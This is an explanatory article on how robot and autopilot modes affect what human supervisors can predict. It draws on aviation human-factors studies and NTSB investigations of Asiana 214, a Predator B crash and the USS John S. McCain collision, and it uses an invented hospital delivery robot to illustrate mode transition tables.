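# Robot modes and predictability: designing behaviour that human supervisors can anticipate

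## Modes, conditions and the supervisor's task

Many robots now work without anyone steering them. A human supervisor watches over them, often from another room, and steps in when a robot gets stuck or is about to do something it should not. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of the ways people and robots work together, alongside shared decision-making and independent work on separate tasks.

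A supervisor has to know what the robot is about to do in order to step in at the right moment. This is easy when the robot always behaves the same way, but harder when it switches between several modes, which are states with different sets of rules, depending on what its sensors detect. Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what the robot will do.

The oldest evidence of this problem comes from airline pilots, who met it long before anyone supervised a delivery robot. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues*, a study of airliner autopilots, treated aviation as an early warning for other fields. Airlines select pilots carefully, train them at length and re-test them every year, so automation that puzzles pilots will probably puzzle other people too. It seems fair to expect the same difficulty in understanding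 robots, since few hospitals will train a robot's supervisor the way airlines train a pilot. The comparison is weaker for the consequences of confusion, because a small robot can usually stop where it stands and an airliner cannot.

### What a supervisor needs to know

*Attune* (2026), a paper on a tool for studying robot operators' attention, describes two ways of remotely overseeing robots such as sidewalk delivery robots. Some operators watch camera feeds continuously. Others respond to alerts, so they join a situation in the middle and have to work out how it began.

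The supervisor needs to know what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, calls the ability to project a system's behaviour the key to successful teamwork with it. Under her older definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) repeats, a person similarly perceives what is there, comprehends what it means and projects what will happen shortly. For example, a supervisor who sees only that a robot has stopped can't tell whether to act. The supervisor also needs to understand, say, that it has stopped for a hospital bed, and to expect it to turn round if the bed stays put.

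The projection also has to come early enough to use. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) ask that people have both the ability and the time to monitor automation and intervene. Otherwise, they point out, an organisation holds overloaded people responsible for actions they could not control. Rare events make this worse. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) still describe staying aware during rare, dangerous events as a fundamental challenge for people who monitor autonomous vehicles.

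Nor can a designer assume one standard moment at which people step in. In the experiment that *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports, the timing of interventions varied with the scenario and, less strongly, with the person's expertise. (The effect sizes, as partial eta squared, were 0.31 and 0.10.)

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, name three requirements for anticipating what a machine will do. The person needs to have a complete and accurate model of the machine's states and the changes between them, sense the events that trigger those changes, and keep track of the machine's current state. Andre and Degani think a display should let the person track the current state without relying on memory. Training can supply the model, but it can't meet the other two requirements while the robot is running.

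### A delivery robot with four modes

An invented example makes the vocabulary easier to follow. A robot carries medicines, linen and blood samples along hospital corridors, while a supervisor at a desk follows it on a map and through its camera. All its behaviour depends on its mode, except for the emergency brake, which always works the same way.

| Mode | What the robot does | What ends the mode |
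|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Drives along its planned route at walking pace | A person, bed or trolley less than two metres ahead: yield |
| Yield | Pulls to the side and stands still | Path clear: deliver. Path blocked for 20 seconds: reroute |
| Reroute | Turns round, drives back to the last junction and searches its map for another way | Another way found: deliver. No other way: park |
| Park | Stands against the wall with its brakes on | The supervisor's "resume" command |

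The robot can also go into park from any of the other modes. It does so at once if the supervisor presses "park now". If the supervisor presses "park at next bay", it continues to the next marked bay in the corridor and parks there. It also parks when its battery charge drops to 15 percent, so that staff can take off anything urgent before it goes to recharge.

The effect of "resume" depends on why the robot parked:

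- If the supervisor parked it, with either button, it goes back to deliver and continues its route.
- If it parked because it found no way through, it goes to reroute and searches again.
- If it parked because of its battery, it goes to deliver with the charging station as its new destination, whatever is still in its drawer.

In all of these cases the supervisor's screen shows the same word, "park".

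### Modes, conditions, branches and transitions

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode as a system's manner of behaviour and adds that modes are mutually exclusive. A large system has several components, each with its own modes, and its state at any moment is the list of active modes. If the delivery robot's drawer had locked and unlocked modes, the robot's state would be a pair, such as "park, unlocked".

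In practice, two modes can be told apart because the same command or event can have different effects in them. A bed in the corridor switches the robot from deliver to yield, but has no effect if the robot is already parked. By that test, the list of four modes is slightly too short. "Resume" does different things to a parked robot depending on its history, so park is three modes that share a name and a screen label.

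A condition is a test that helps decide what the robot does next, such as "path blocked for 20 seconds". Conditions create branches, which are the different things the robot could do next in a given situation. For example, a robot in yield mode with a bed in its way returns to deliver mode if the bed moves, or switches to reroute mode if the bed stays. Reroute mode then branches again, depending on whether the map shows another way.

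A transition is a change from one mode to another. Vakil and Hansman break it into a starting mode, an ending mode, the conditions that must hold, and the new mode's target value. The target is easy to overlook. For example, after a low battery, "resume" puts the robot into the familiar deliver mode, and the only difference is that the target is now the charging station.

Vakil and Hansman sort transitions into three kinds from the point of view of the person in charge.

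A **commanded transition** takes effect as soon as the person selects it. When a pilot switches on altitude hold, for example, the autopilot holds the altitude. "Park now" works the same way on the delivery robot.

An **armed transition** happens only after someone selects it and a further event then occurs. For example, a pilot arms the descent to the runway, but the descent begins only when the aircraft meets the radio beam that marks the correct slope. A robot's "Park at next bay" command works the same way. The robot may reach the bay a minute after the supervisor presses the button, and if the shift changes in that minute, the new supervisor will see the robot park for no visible reason.

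An **uncommanded transition** depends entirely on conditions outside the person's control. Autopilots make these transitions mostly to protect the aircraft, for instance when it flies too fast, or because something has failed. The delivery robot makes one whenever it stops waiting and turns round, and another when its battery runs low.

"Resume" fits none of these neatly. The supervisor decides when the change happens, but the mode and target that follow depend on the reason stored in the robot's memory. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes a similar pattern in cockpits, called indirect mode changes, where the system changes its own status based on the pilot's input, its internal logic and sensor data.

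Designers can rely on commanded transitions. The robot in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) tightens and releases bolts in a fixed sequence of steps, and its software starts each step only after the human operator has validated the previous one. The software makes only one automatic change, returning the system to its last safe state when it detects a fault. Relying on commands in this way requires somebody to attend to every step. A hospital that buys a delivery robot to save staff time would not accept that, so its robot will make uncommanded transitions.

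### Why designers add modes

Modes let one machine behave in quite different ways. According to Vakil and Hansman, modes multiply because designers add one whenever a new function neither extends an existing function nor combines existing ones. For example, autopilots had long had a mode that held a chosen vertical speed, which the system measured from air pressure. Designers later wanted to hold a chosen angle relative to the ground. No setting of the old mode could do this because it measured against the air, so they added a flight path angle mode and kept the old one.

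The same would happen in the hospital. Suppose the robot's first version had only two modes, deliver and park. A request that it drive slowly past the wards at night would need no new mode, because the designer could lower the speed limit in deliver. A request that it find its own way round a blocked corridor would need one. In deliver the robot follows a planned route and in park it stands still, and no combination of the two would make it turn round and search a map. So the designer adds a reroute mode, with conditions for entering and leaving it. Each such addition is reasonable on its own, so nobody stops the list of modes from growing.

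The number of functions in a device tends to grow faster than the number of controls. Andre and Degani describe a universal remote control with one set of buttons for a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. If a viewer starts a film in the video recorder's mode and presses "mute" when the phone rings, nothing happens, because "mute" works only in the television's mode. The remote doesn't show which mode is active. "Resume" on the delivery robot saves buttons in the same way.

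Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, conclude from their studies of airline pilots and related work that flexible systems demand more of their supervisors. Such a system gives its user many ways to do a task under different circumstances, so the supervisor must know more about how it works and which mode suits which situation. Keeping track of which mode is active and what the automation is doing in it is also a new demand on the supervisor's attention. Sarter and Woods argue that when designers add modes without supporting this extra work, they can create new kinds of error and new paths to failure.

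Woods and Sarter criticise unsupported flexibility, which leaves room for useful modes. A robot without a reroute mode would be simpler to supervise but would often get stuck behind beds. People can also ignore modes they don't need, as the airline training managers did who told Woods and Sarter that they did not use some features. But this only works for modes that a person selects, and the robot enters reroute without asking. Uncommanded transitions therefore probably add more to the supervisor's difficulty than the number of modes does.

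### Mode error, mode confusion and automation surprise

Writers on automation often confuse these three terms, and Andre and Degani complained that everybody used the ill-defined phrase "automation surprises". The terms are worth distinguishing because they describe things that happen at different times.

Mode confusion is a mismatch between how a robot behaves and the supervisor's mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the robot works and what it will do. Degani and colleagues trace it to three difficulties. People may misidentify the current mode, as when a supervisor mistakes a parked robot for a yielding one, know the mode but not how the system behaves in it, or fail to anticipate the result of the next transition. Confusion can go unnoticed for a long time if the robot happens to behave as the supervisor expects in the situations that come up.

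A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats it as a joint breakdown, because the user has to lose track of the mode and the system has to interpret the same input differently in different modes. For example, if a robot carrying blood samples has parked because its battery is low, a supervisor who presses "resume" to send it on to the laboratory will send the samples to the charging station instead.

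An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays. They may notice it only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, for instance, and by then they may have too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

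Degani himself experienced all three in order. Driving on a wet highway at night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was still engaged. This was the confusion, and nothing in the car's behaviour revealed it. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot to slow down, which would have been right with the system off but was a mode error with it on. When the car dropped just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and the car sped into an intersection that was luckily empty.

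Andre and Degani found that the controls looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged and waiting. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told whether it would take over when he lifted his foot, unless he remembered the last transition.

### Predictability, legibility and transparency

Roboticists also use "predictable" in a narrower sense, to describe movement. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguished it from legibility. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

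Their model supposes that people expect a robot to be efficient. Efficiency here means a low cost C, which might be the length of the path. The most predictable path ξ to a known goal is then the cheapest one, and its predictability score is exp(−C[ξ]), which falls as the path becomes more wasteful. For legibility, the observer weighs each possible goal G by Bayes' rule:

P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | G) × P(G)

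A path is more legible the sooner this probability settles on the true goal. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of two targets side by side, where a straight reach is predictable but ambiguous, while an early curve away from the wrong target is more legible but less efficient. Dragan and Srinivasa confirmed this conflict between predictability and legibility in experiments with novices. They also found that some exaggeration helps to show intent, but too much confuses people and lowers their confidence about what the robot is doing.

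This work covers only part of a supervisor's problem. It assumes one goal and scores the path towards it. The delivery robot's supervisor usually knows the destination but may not know whether the robot will wait, turn round or park on the way, which depends on its conditions. A robot could therefore drive its whole route in the expected manner and still be unpredictable in this wider sense.

Transparency means showing people the robot's state or its reasons, though usage varies a good deal. Endsley ties transparency to why a system is acting as it is and predictability to what it will do next, whereas the slide deck *Explainable and Transparent AI* makes predictability one of the goals of a transparent interface. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) varied a robot's explainability, legibility and predictability separately, and found that predictability affected people's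 overall transparency scores. "Legibility" has a second meaning in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026), which uses it for how correctly people interpret a message the robot sends on purpose, for example with lights.

The simplest approach is to treat transparency as something a designer provides and predictability as a result to test for, because the first does not guarantee the second. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, observe that a robot's hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure. The delivery robot standing by a wall could be in yield or in park, and the two can look the same for up to 20 seconds. A lamp that shows "yield" would identify the mode at once, but a supervisor who has never learned the 20-second rule would still not expect the robot to turn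 round.

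## How supervisors lose track of what an automated system is doing

Accident investigations give the most detailed accounts of mode confusion in service, because investigators can compare a machine's recorded modes with what its crew remember believing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the three accidents that follow, which involved an airliner, a remotely piloted aircraft and a warship. Although none of these was a robot like the one in the hospital corridor, each responded to its controls differently depending on its mode, and its crew lost track of that mode.

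### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 struck the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain new to the 777. An instructor sat beside him, and a relief first officer watched from a third seat. The pilot had to manage the descent without the radio beam that normally marks the correct slope, because it was out of service.

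In a Boeing 777, the autopilot raises and lowers the nose, and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers. Which of them holds the speed depends on the mode. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of descent while the autothrottle holds the speed. In flight level change mode, the autopilot holds the speed by tilting the nose, and the autothrottle sets the thrust for a climb or descent to the selected altitude.

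Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, follows the approach mode by mode, drawing on the NTSB's full report:

1. About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was 450 feet too high. The pilot set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if he had to abandon the landing.
2. To descend faster, he switched from vertical speed to flight level change. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb. The nose came up and the thrust levers moved forward.
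3. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down.
4. Pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle to a mode called "hold", in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control the speed.

The pilot believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would go back to holding the speed he had selected. He also counted on a feature that re-engages the autothrottle when the aircraft flies too slowly. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports a talk in which two of the investigators explained that this feature does not work in hold mode.

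He was therefore wrong about the automation twice within a few seconds. The first time, he had apparently forgotten the 3,000-foot target he had set less than a minute earlier, but he noticed at once when the nose rose. He reacted, meaning only to reduce thrust, and caused the second transition, an indirect mode change of the kind that Woods and Sarter described. This time the aircraft did what he wanted, so nothing in its movement revealed the change.

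The cockpit's mode display highlighted the mode change for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. The instructor was busy changing the flaps when the pilot selected flight level change mode, and the pilot did not call out his selection, although the airline's procedures required it.

The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) explains that the instructor switched off the flight directors, which display steering guidance to each pilot, and then switched his own back on. The two were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held the approach speed of 137 knots. Airline crews had an informal habit of turning these switches off and on again, but according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention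 the effect on the autothrottle.

At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots, but only momentarily, because its speed was falling. The idling engines and overly fast descent were also signs of a problem. Once the speed was too low, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice and the pilot flying took at least 24. They tried to climb away when they were less than 100 feet up, which was too late.

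The NTSB listed four crew errors as the probable causes of the Asiana Flight 214 crash: the pilots mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored the speed poorly and delayed abandoning the landing. It listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately and which made mode error more likely. It attributed the loss of speed control to the pilot's misunderstanding of how the automation worked, and called for a simpler design as well as better training.

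FlightGlobal reports that a test pilot from the US aviation regulator, who had flown a 787 with a similar autothrottle, told investigators he did not understand the feature either. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that it was widely known. However, a ground instructor at Asiana said he had warned the accident pilot's class about it. The warning was evidently not enough for the pilot to recall the exception during a busy minute near the ground.

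### The Predator B crash near Nogales

The second accident is closer to robot supervision, because the pilot was on the ground and the aircraft could fly by itself. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone with a 66-foot wingspan was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. It crashed in Arizona within 100 yards of a house, but no one was hurt.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from the first, and a payload operator used the second to control the camera. The pilot could move control of the aircraft to the second console if the first one failed. Both had a "condition lever", and its function depended on whether the console was controlling the aircraft or the camera. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) sets out the two functions:

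| Lever position | Console controls the aircraft | Console controls the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

When the first console froze during the flight, the pilot switched control to the camera operator's console, where the lever normally stood in the middle. He did not consult the checklist, which called for moving that lever forward first. The second console was now in aircraft mode with the lever still in the middle, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

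The engine shut down although nobody had moved the lever. The lever's position had been harmless until the transition changed its meaning. A designer who looks for mode errors only in what people press or move would miss this error.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The display in front of him was set up for the camera operator, who did not normally need engine data, so it showed none. A lower display showed the fault among several other highlighted warnings, in no order of priority, and the same tone sounded for every kind of fault. The second console had not frozen too, but he could not tell. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

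Instead he started the procedure for a lost radio link, which sends the aircraft round a fixed loop by itself until someone restores contact. The aircraft began the loop, but without engine power it sank below the reach of the ground antenna. It was also shutting down systems to save its battery, including its satellite link and the transponder that let air traffic controllers track it. Each automatic response had a purpose, but together they left the pilot with less and less information and control.

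The NTSB found the lost-link loop quite complex, and pilots did not know what path the aircraft would take first. One pilot had entered the loop's altitude before take-off and did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. He did not understand that the aircraft would then descend if it lost its link. A delivery robot that switches to a special behaviour when its wireless connection drops poses the same problem for its supervisor, who will rarely see that behaviour and can't correct the robot while it is disconnected.

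The official probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the control station. The lever is not listed as a cause or an associated factor. In the body of its letter, however, the NTSB states that giving one lever two functions can cause an unsafe condition, and its first request is for a system change to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. The same thing had already happened in July 2004 to a very similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard, but that crew managed to restart the engine.

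### The USS John S. McCain collision

On 21 August 2017 the crew of the destroyer John S. McCain lost track of which station was steering the ship, and it turned across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died in the collision.

Sailors could steer the McCain from several stations. The relevant ones were the helm and lee helm, both on the bridge, and aft steering, at the stern. A touchscreen system transferred control between them. The steering was in "backup manual" mode. *The Maritime Executive*'s "NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision" explains that crews on this and similar ships commonly used that mode, although the written guidance made "computer-assisted manual" the normal one. In computer-assisted mode, two people had to act before steering could move to another station. In backup manual, one person was enough, and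 according to the Navy report that Paradies (2017) quotes, any other station could take control at any time.

The captain wanted the helmsman to steer while a second sailor at the lee helm controlled the propellers. During the handover, steering went to the lee helm as well, at 05:20:39 according to the NTSB's full report, quoted in Professional Mariner. At that moment the steering also changed from backup to computer-assisted mode, and the rudders moved from three degrees starboard to the centre. The ship began turning to port, towards the tanker's path.

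The helmsman believed the steering had failed, but it had moved to the next station. The captain responded by slowing the ship, which made matters worse because of a second mode. The throttles could work as a linked pair or separately, and according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, they were working separately. The lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft, which fell to 44 revolutions a minute while the starboard shaft kept turning at 87, so the ship turned faster. According to an NTSB finding reproduced in PassageMaker, nobody on the bridge recognised the mismatch because nobody was monitoring the lee helmsman's response to orders.

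Steering control then moved back and forth between the bridge and aft steering for 26 seconds, during which someone aft briefly put the rudder hard to port. The bridge regained control less than a minute before the ships collided at 05:24.

A physical wheel or lever would have given the crew more feedback. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the NTSB as saying that an operator who can neither feel nor see the position of a mechanical control may miss important feedback. According to Paradies (2019), the NTSB also found that the propulsion and steering-transfer screens did not meet the US military's human-factors standards.

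The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists backup manual mode as a contributing factor because the mode allowed one person to transfer steering unintentionally. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* recommends that the Navy instruct destroyer crews to use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency.

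The McCain case is relevant to handovers between supervisors, but it has little bearing on robots that choose their own actions, because the ship's automation did no planning. If two people at two desks can both command a delivery robot, each needs to know who is in control. Otherwise, when the robot ignores a command because the other desk is in control, it will look broken.

### What accidents leave out

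The official probable causes of these accidents are mostly about people and organisations. The features a designer could change, such as the hold mode, the shared lever and the one-person transfer, appear further down, under contributing factors and recommendations. A robot designer who read only the probable causes would conclude that the remedy was training and discipline.

Accident reports also lack a comparison group. According to Claims Journal (2014), the 777 entered service in 1995 and the Asiana crash was its first fatal one. In the 18 years between, other crews may have put the autothrottle into hold in the same way and noticed in time, but the accident reports don't include those cases. The reports show how a mode can contribute to a disaster, but not how often it confuses people or whether another design would have confused them less.

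Incident reports cover the less serious events. American pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which offers them some amnesty. Vakil and Hansman describe a search of its reports from 1990 to 1994 for words such as "mode", "capture" and "annunciation". Of the 300 reports it returned, 184 concerned crews' problems with automation. The most common categories were programming errors, mode transition problems and insufficient understanding of the automation, and 62.7 percent of the reports involved height or speed.

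That percentage probably overstates the share of vertical problems. Air traffic control radar measures altitude more precisely than position, so pilots may be more likely to report a deviation in height, knowing that a controller has seen it. The reports are also voluntary, and nobody knows how many flights had no report. But they do show that mode problems were a familiar part of airline flying and not limited to the few flights that crashed.

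### Simulator and eye-tracking studies

In an experiment published in 1994, Sarter and Woods gave 20 airline pilots the same events in a Boeing 737-300 simulator and counted how many missed them. They built the flight around situations known to be troublesome from earlier surveys and incident reports, and used each one to test what the pilots knew about the flight management system and whether they were keeping track of it. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but the tests exposed gaps in their understanding that would matter in unusual situations with little time to think.

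Sarter and Woods later ran a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, an aircraft with more autonomous automation. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the automation did more without instruction and its parts depended more on each other. This is the aviation finding most relevant to robots, because designers are trying to make robots more autonomous too.

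These experiments left open whether pilots failed to look at the mode display or looked and failed to understand it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens investigated this in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator while equipment tracked their eyes. Both failures occurred. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode display. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. At other times they looked at the display but did not work out how the new mode would affect the aircraft's behaviour.

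Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots failed to detect 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appeared round each new mode (quoted in AeroSafety World, 2008). They also found that some pilots wrongly believed that every vertical navigation mode took its target altitude from the programmed flight plan. These pilots could read the mode's name correctly and still expect the wrong altitude.

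A missed mode change is not always a mode error, because a pilot who selects a mode and expects the change may not look at the display, possibly without any harm. Researchers also fill their simulator scenarios with difficult events, so an hour in a simulator may contain more of them than months of ordinary flying. The studies therefore measure how people cope with confusing situations, but provide little evidence of how often those situations arise.

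The eye-tracking result is probably the most useful one for robot designers. The pilots were professionals whose job included monitoring the display in front of them. A supervisor who glances at a map of several robots is unlikely to do better with a small label that changes from "yield" to "reroute". Better displays can help, but designers can't assume that showing a mode will make people aware of it.

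### Surveys of pilots

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, surveyed Boeing 757 pilots at two airlines early in the aircraft's service and again a year later, receiving 166 responses and then 133. Vakil and Hansman reproduce his results. One item asked pilots how far they agreed that "there are still things that happen that surprise me" in the aircraft's automation. In the second survey, over half of the respondents were still being surprised. Pilots also reported that they did not understand some modes and features of the flight management system.

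A more recent survey suggests that pilots learn much about the automation on the job. In a 2012 study cited by one of the Asiana investigators and summarised by Rosenkrans, 60 percent of pilots said they had not felt fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown regular passenger services for about three months. They estimated that 42 percent of what they knew about it came from that experience rather than the classroom.

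Surveys record pilots' opinions, and pilots can overestimate or underestimate how well they understand the automation. A pilot who agrees with Wiener's statement might have one trivial surprise a year or a frightening one every week. A pilot who disagrees may understand the automation well, or may hold a wrong belief that no flight has yet exposed, as the Asiana captain did about the autothrottle. Vakil and Hansman add that the two surveys could not establish how long pilots take to master the automation, and call for a study comparing pilots with different amounts of experience.

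Most of the surveyed pilots were still being surprised by the automation after at least a year of regular flying, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to beginners and doesn't disappear after a few weeks' practice.

### Supervisors of search-and-rescue robots

There is less direct evidence from robots in the field. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) analysed 16 missions, about ten hours in all, in which teams of ground robots searched caves and an outdoor test site for objects such as helmets, ropes and a dummy survivor. The missions copied a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran for underground search robots.

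Four of the missions were earlier cave runs. The other twelve were a controlled comparison, with two expert operators and three or four robots at a time. In six runs, the operator could redirect the robots or drive them by remote control. In the other six, the operator could confirm the objects the robots found but could not control where the robots went. The teams with an active operator found 90 of 96 objects, and the robots that navigated on their own found 81.

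The hands-off runs help show how predictable the robots were, because operators had to watch decisions they might otherwise have overruled. In one run, the robots took paths that seemed to leave too little time to cover the course but then covered it quickly, and an operator admitted to having "predicted incorrectly". In another, the operator was surprised when a robot got through a narrow gap and then stopped exploring because the software had generated no further task for it. Sometimes the operators could not work out what the robots were trying to do.

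The way these robots divide their work may be part of the difficulty. They bid against each other for tasks, and one robot can finish an exploration that another began. A robot may also break off to carry data back towards the base or because its battery is low. An operator who sees a robot turn round may not know which of these is the reason. The delivery robot's supervisor has a similar problem on a smaller scale.

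Wrong predictions led to both unnecessary and missed interventions. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators lacked confidence in the robots and took over, and the robots then rolled over and damaged their hardware. In a hands-off run, an operator would have steered a four-legged robot away from a grassy area, but let it walk in, and it fell. The operators couldn't always tell in advance whether their judgement or the robots' would be better.

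Both operators had taken part in about 100 earlier runs, so inexperience does not explain their difficulty. But the study had only two operators, and its evidence about their predictions comes from interviews after each run. Robinson and colleagues did not ask for predictions beforehand or count how many were wrong. The study shows that experts can misread capable robots in realistic conditions, but it does not show how often this happens or separate confusion about modes from other reasons for surprise.

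### Safer aircraft with more modes

Aviation became safer as aircraft gained modes, which is an obvious objection to the evidence that modes confuse people and that this confusion causes accidents. The Boeing 727 of 1964 had four vertical modes and no autothrottle. By 2004, according to researchers quoted in AeroSafety World, a typical airliner had about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height. Yet Boeing's figures for 1988 to 1997, which Vakil and Hansman reproduce, show that newer generations of aircraft generally had lower rates of accidents that destroyed the aircraft.

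Investigators attributed about 70 percent of such accidents to crews, both over the long run and in the most recent decade. But if the total fell while that share stayed the same, accidents attributed to crews also became rarer, so the steady share is a weak objection.

A better reply is that the generations differed in much more than their modes. Newer aircraft also had more reliable engines and better warning systems, and the automation itself removed some dangers, for example by flying more accurately than a tired pilot. The figures show the combined effect of all these changes, so modes could have caused some deaths while the other changes prevented many more. Vakil and Hansman also warn that such accidents are too rare for firm conclusions about trends.

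Each generation of aircraft had a spike in its accident rate shortly after entering service, followed by a decline. The A320, which departed further from earlier designs than most, had an early crash at an air show, but its safety record then improved. Vakil and Hansman suggest that airlines discover problems with new automation in service and then address them through training, procedures or modifications. This explanation is plausible, but new hardware and unfamiliar handling could produce the same spike.

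The objection is right that a machine with more modes is not necessarily more dangerous overall. A useful mode, such as reroute, can be worth an occasional surprise. But the airlines' good record also depended on two trained pilots in every cockpit, a system for reporting surprises, and automation that stayed much the same for years while people learned its faults. If a maker changes a robot's rules with every software update, supervisors may never get past the early period of discovering what the robot does.

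## Listing and counting the modes, conditions and branches

A robot's designer can find some of the places where its behaviour will puzzle supervisors before anyone supervises it. The designer draws the robot's modes, lists every condition that moves it from one mode to another, and counts the ways each change can happen. Airlines needed years of service to learn where their automation puzzled pilots. The drawing is probably more useful than the count. The count is a rough guide to where trouble is likely, and a survey of airline pilots gives some support for using it that way.

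### Drawing the modes

Vakil and Hansman describe automation with mode transition diagrams. Each mode is a box, and an arrow joins it to any mode that can follow. They label each arrow with the conditions for the transition, the feedback the pilot receives and the target in the new mode. They use one symbol for conditions that a pilot meets by pressing or turning something, and another for conditions that the automation detects. An arrow can also lead back to the box it came from, as when a pilot dials in a new rate of descent, which changes the target but not the mode.

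A table can hold the same information, with a row for each mode the robot leaves and a column for each mode it enters. In the delivery robot's table below, "park trigger" means any of three events: the supervisor presses "park now", the robot reaches a bay after "park at next bay", or its battery drops to 15 percent.

| From | To deliver | To yield | To reroute | To park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | – | Obstacle within two metres | Never | Park trigger |
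| Yield | Path clear | – | Path blocked for 20 seconds | Park trigger |
| Reroute | Another way found | Never | – | No other way, or park trigger |
| Park | "Resume", if the supervisor parked it or its battery was low | Never | "Resume", if it had found no way through | – |

Nine of the 12 possible changes can happen. The other three cells are worth checking, because an empty cell may be an oversight. Two are empty on purpose, because a parked robot has no reason to yield and a delivering robot always yields before it reroutes. But nobody has written a rule for a rerouting robot that meets a second trolley on its way back to the junction, so only the emergency brake would act. A supervisor who has watched the robot pull aside for trolleys all morning would expect it to pull aside again.

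Vakil and Hansman's rule is to include every condition that makes a difference in operation. They worked from the manuals that airlines give their flight crews, since pilots probably build their mental models from the same material. A diagram of the underlying software would contain more variables than anyone could follow. A very coarse diagram might omit the position of the wing flaps, and then nobody could use it to predict what the aircraft would do. For the delivery robot, the diagram should include "path blocked for 20 seconds" but not the individual laser readings behind it.

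However, manuals can leave out conditions that matter. On some Boeing 737s, turning the altitude knob starts a two-second timer, and the aircraft can't begin to level off at the selected altitude until the timer runs out. A pilot who keeps turning the knob near that altitude can therefore prevent the aircraft from levelling off when expected. Vakil and Hansman found similar timers in several other airliners. The training material did not document them, and simulator tests were needed to establish what they did. A designer who draws the diagram from the manual should therefore test whether the robot follows each arrow as drawn.

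### Counting the modes

The simplest measure is the number of modes. Vakil and Hansman used it to compare four generations of Boeing airliners. Their lists of vertical and speed modes grow from four entries for the 727 to ten for the 747 of 1973 and 18 for the 757 of 1983, including two automatic protections against flying too slowly or too fast. The 777 of 1995 added only a few more, among them the flight path angle mode. Designers also removed some modes, including the 747's turbulence mode, probably because a better altitude hold made it unnecessary.

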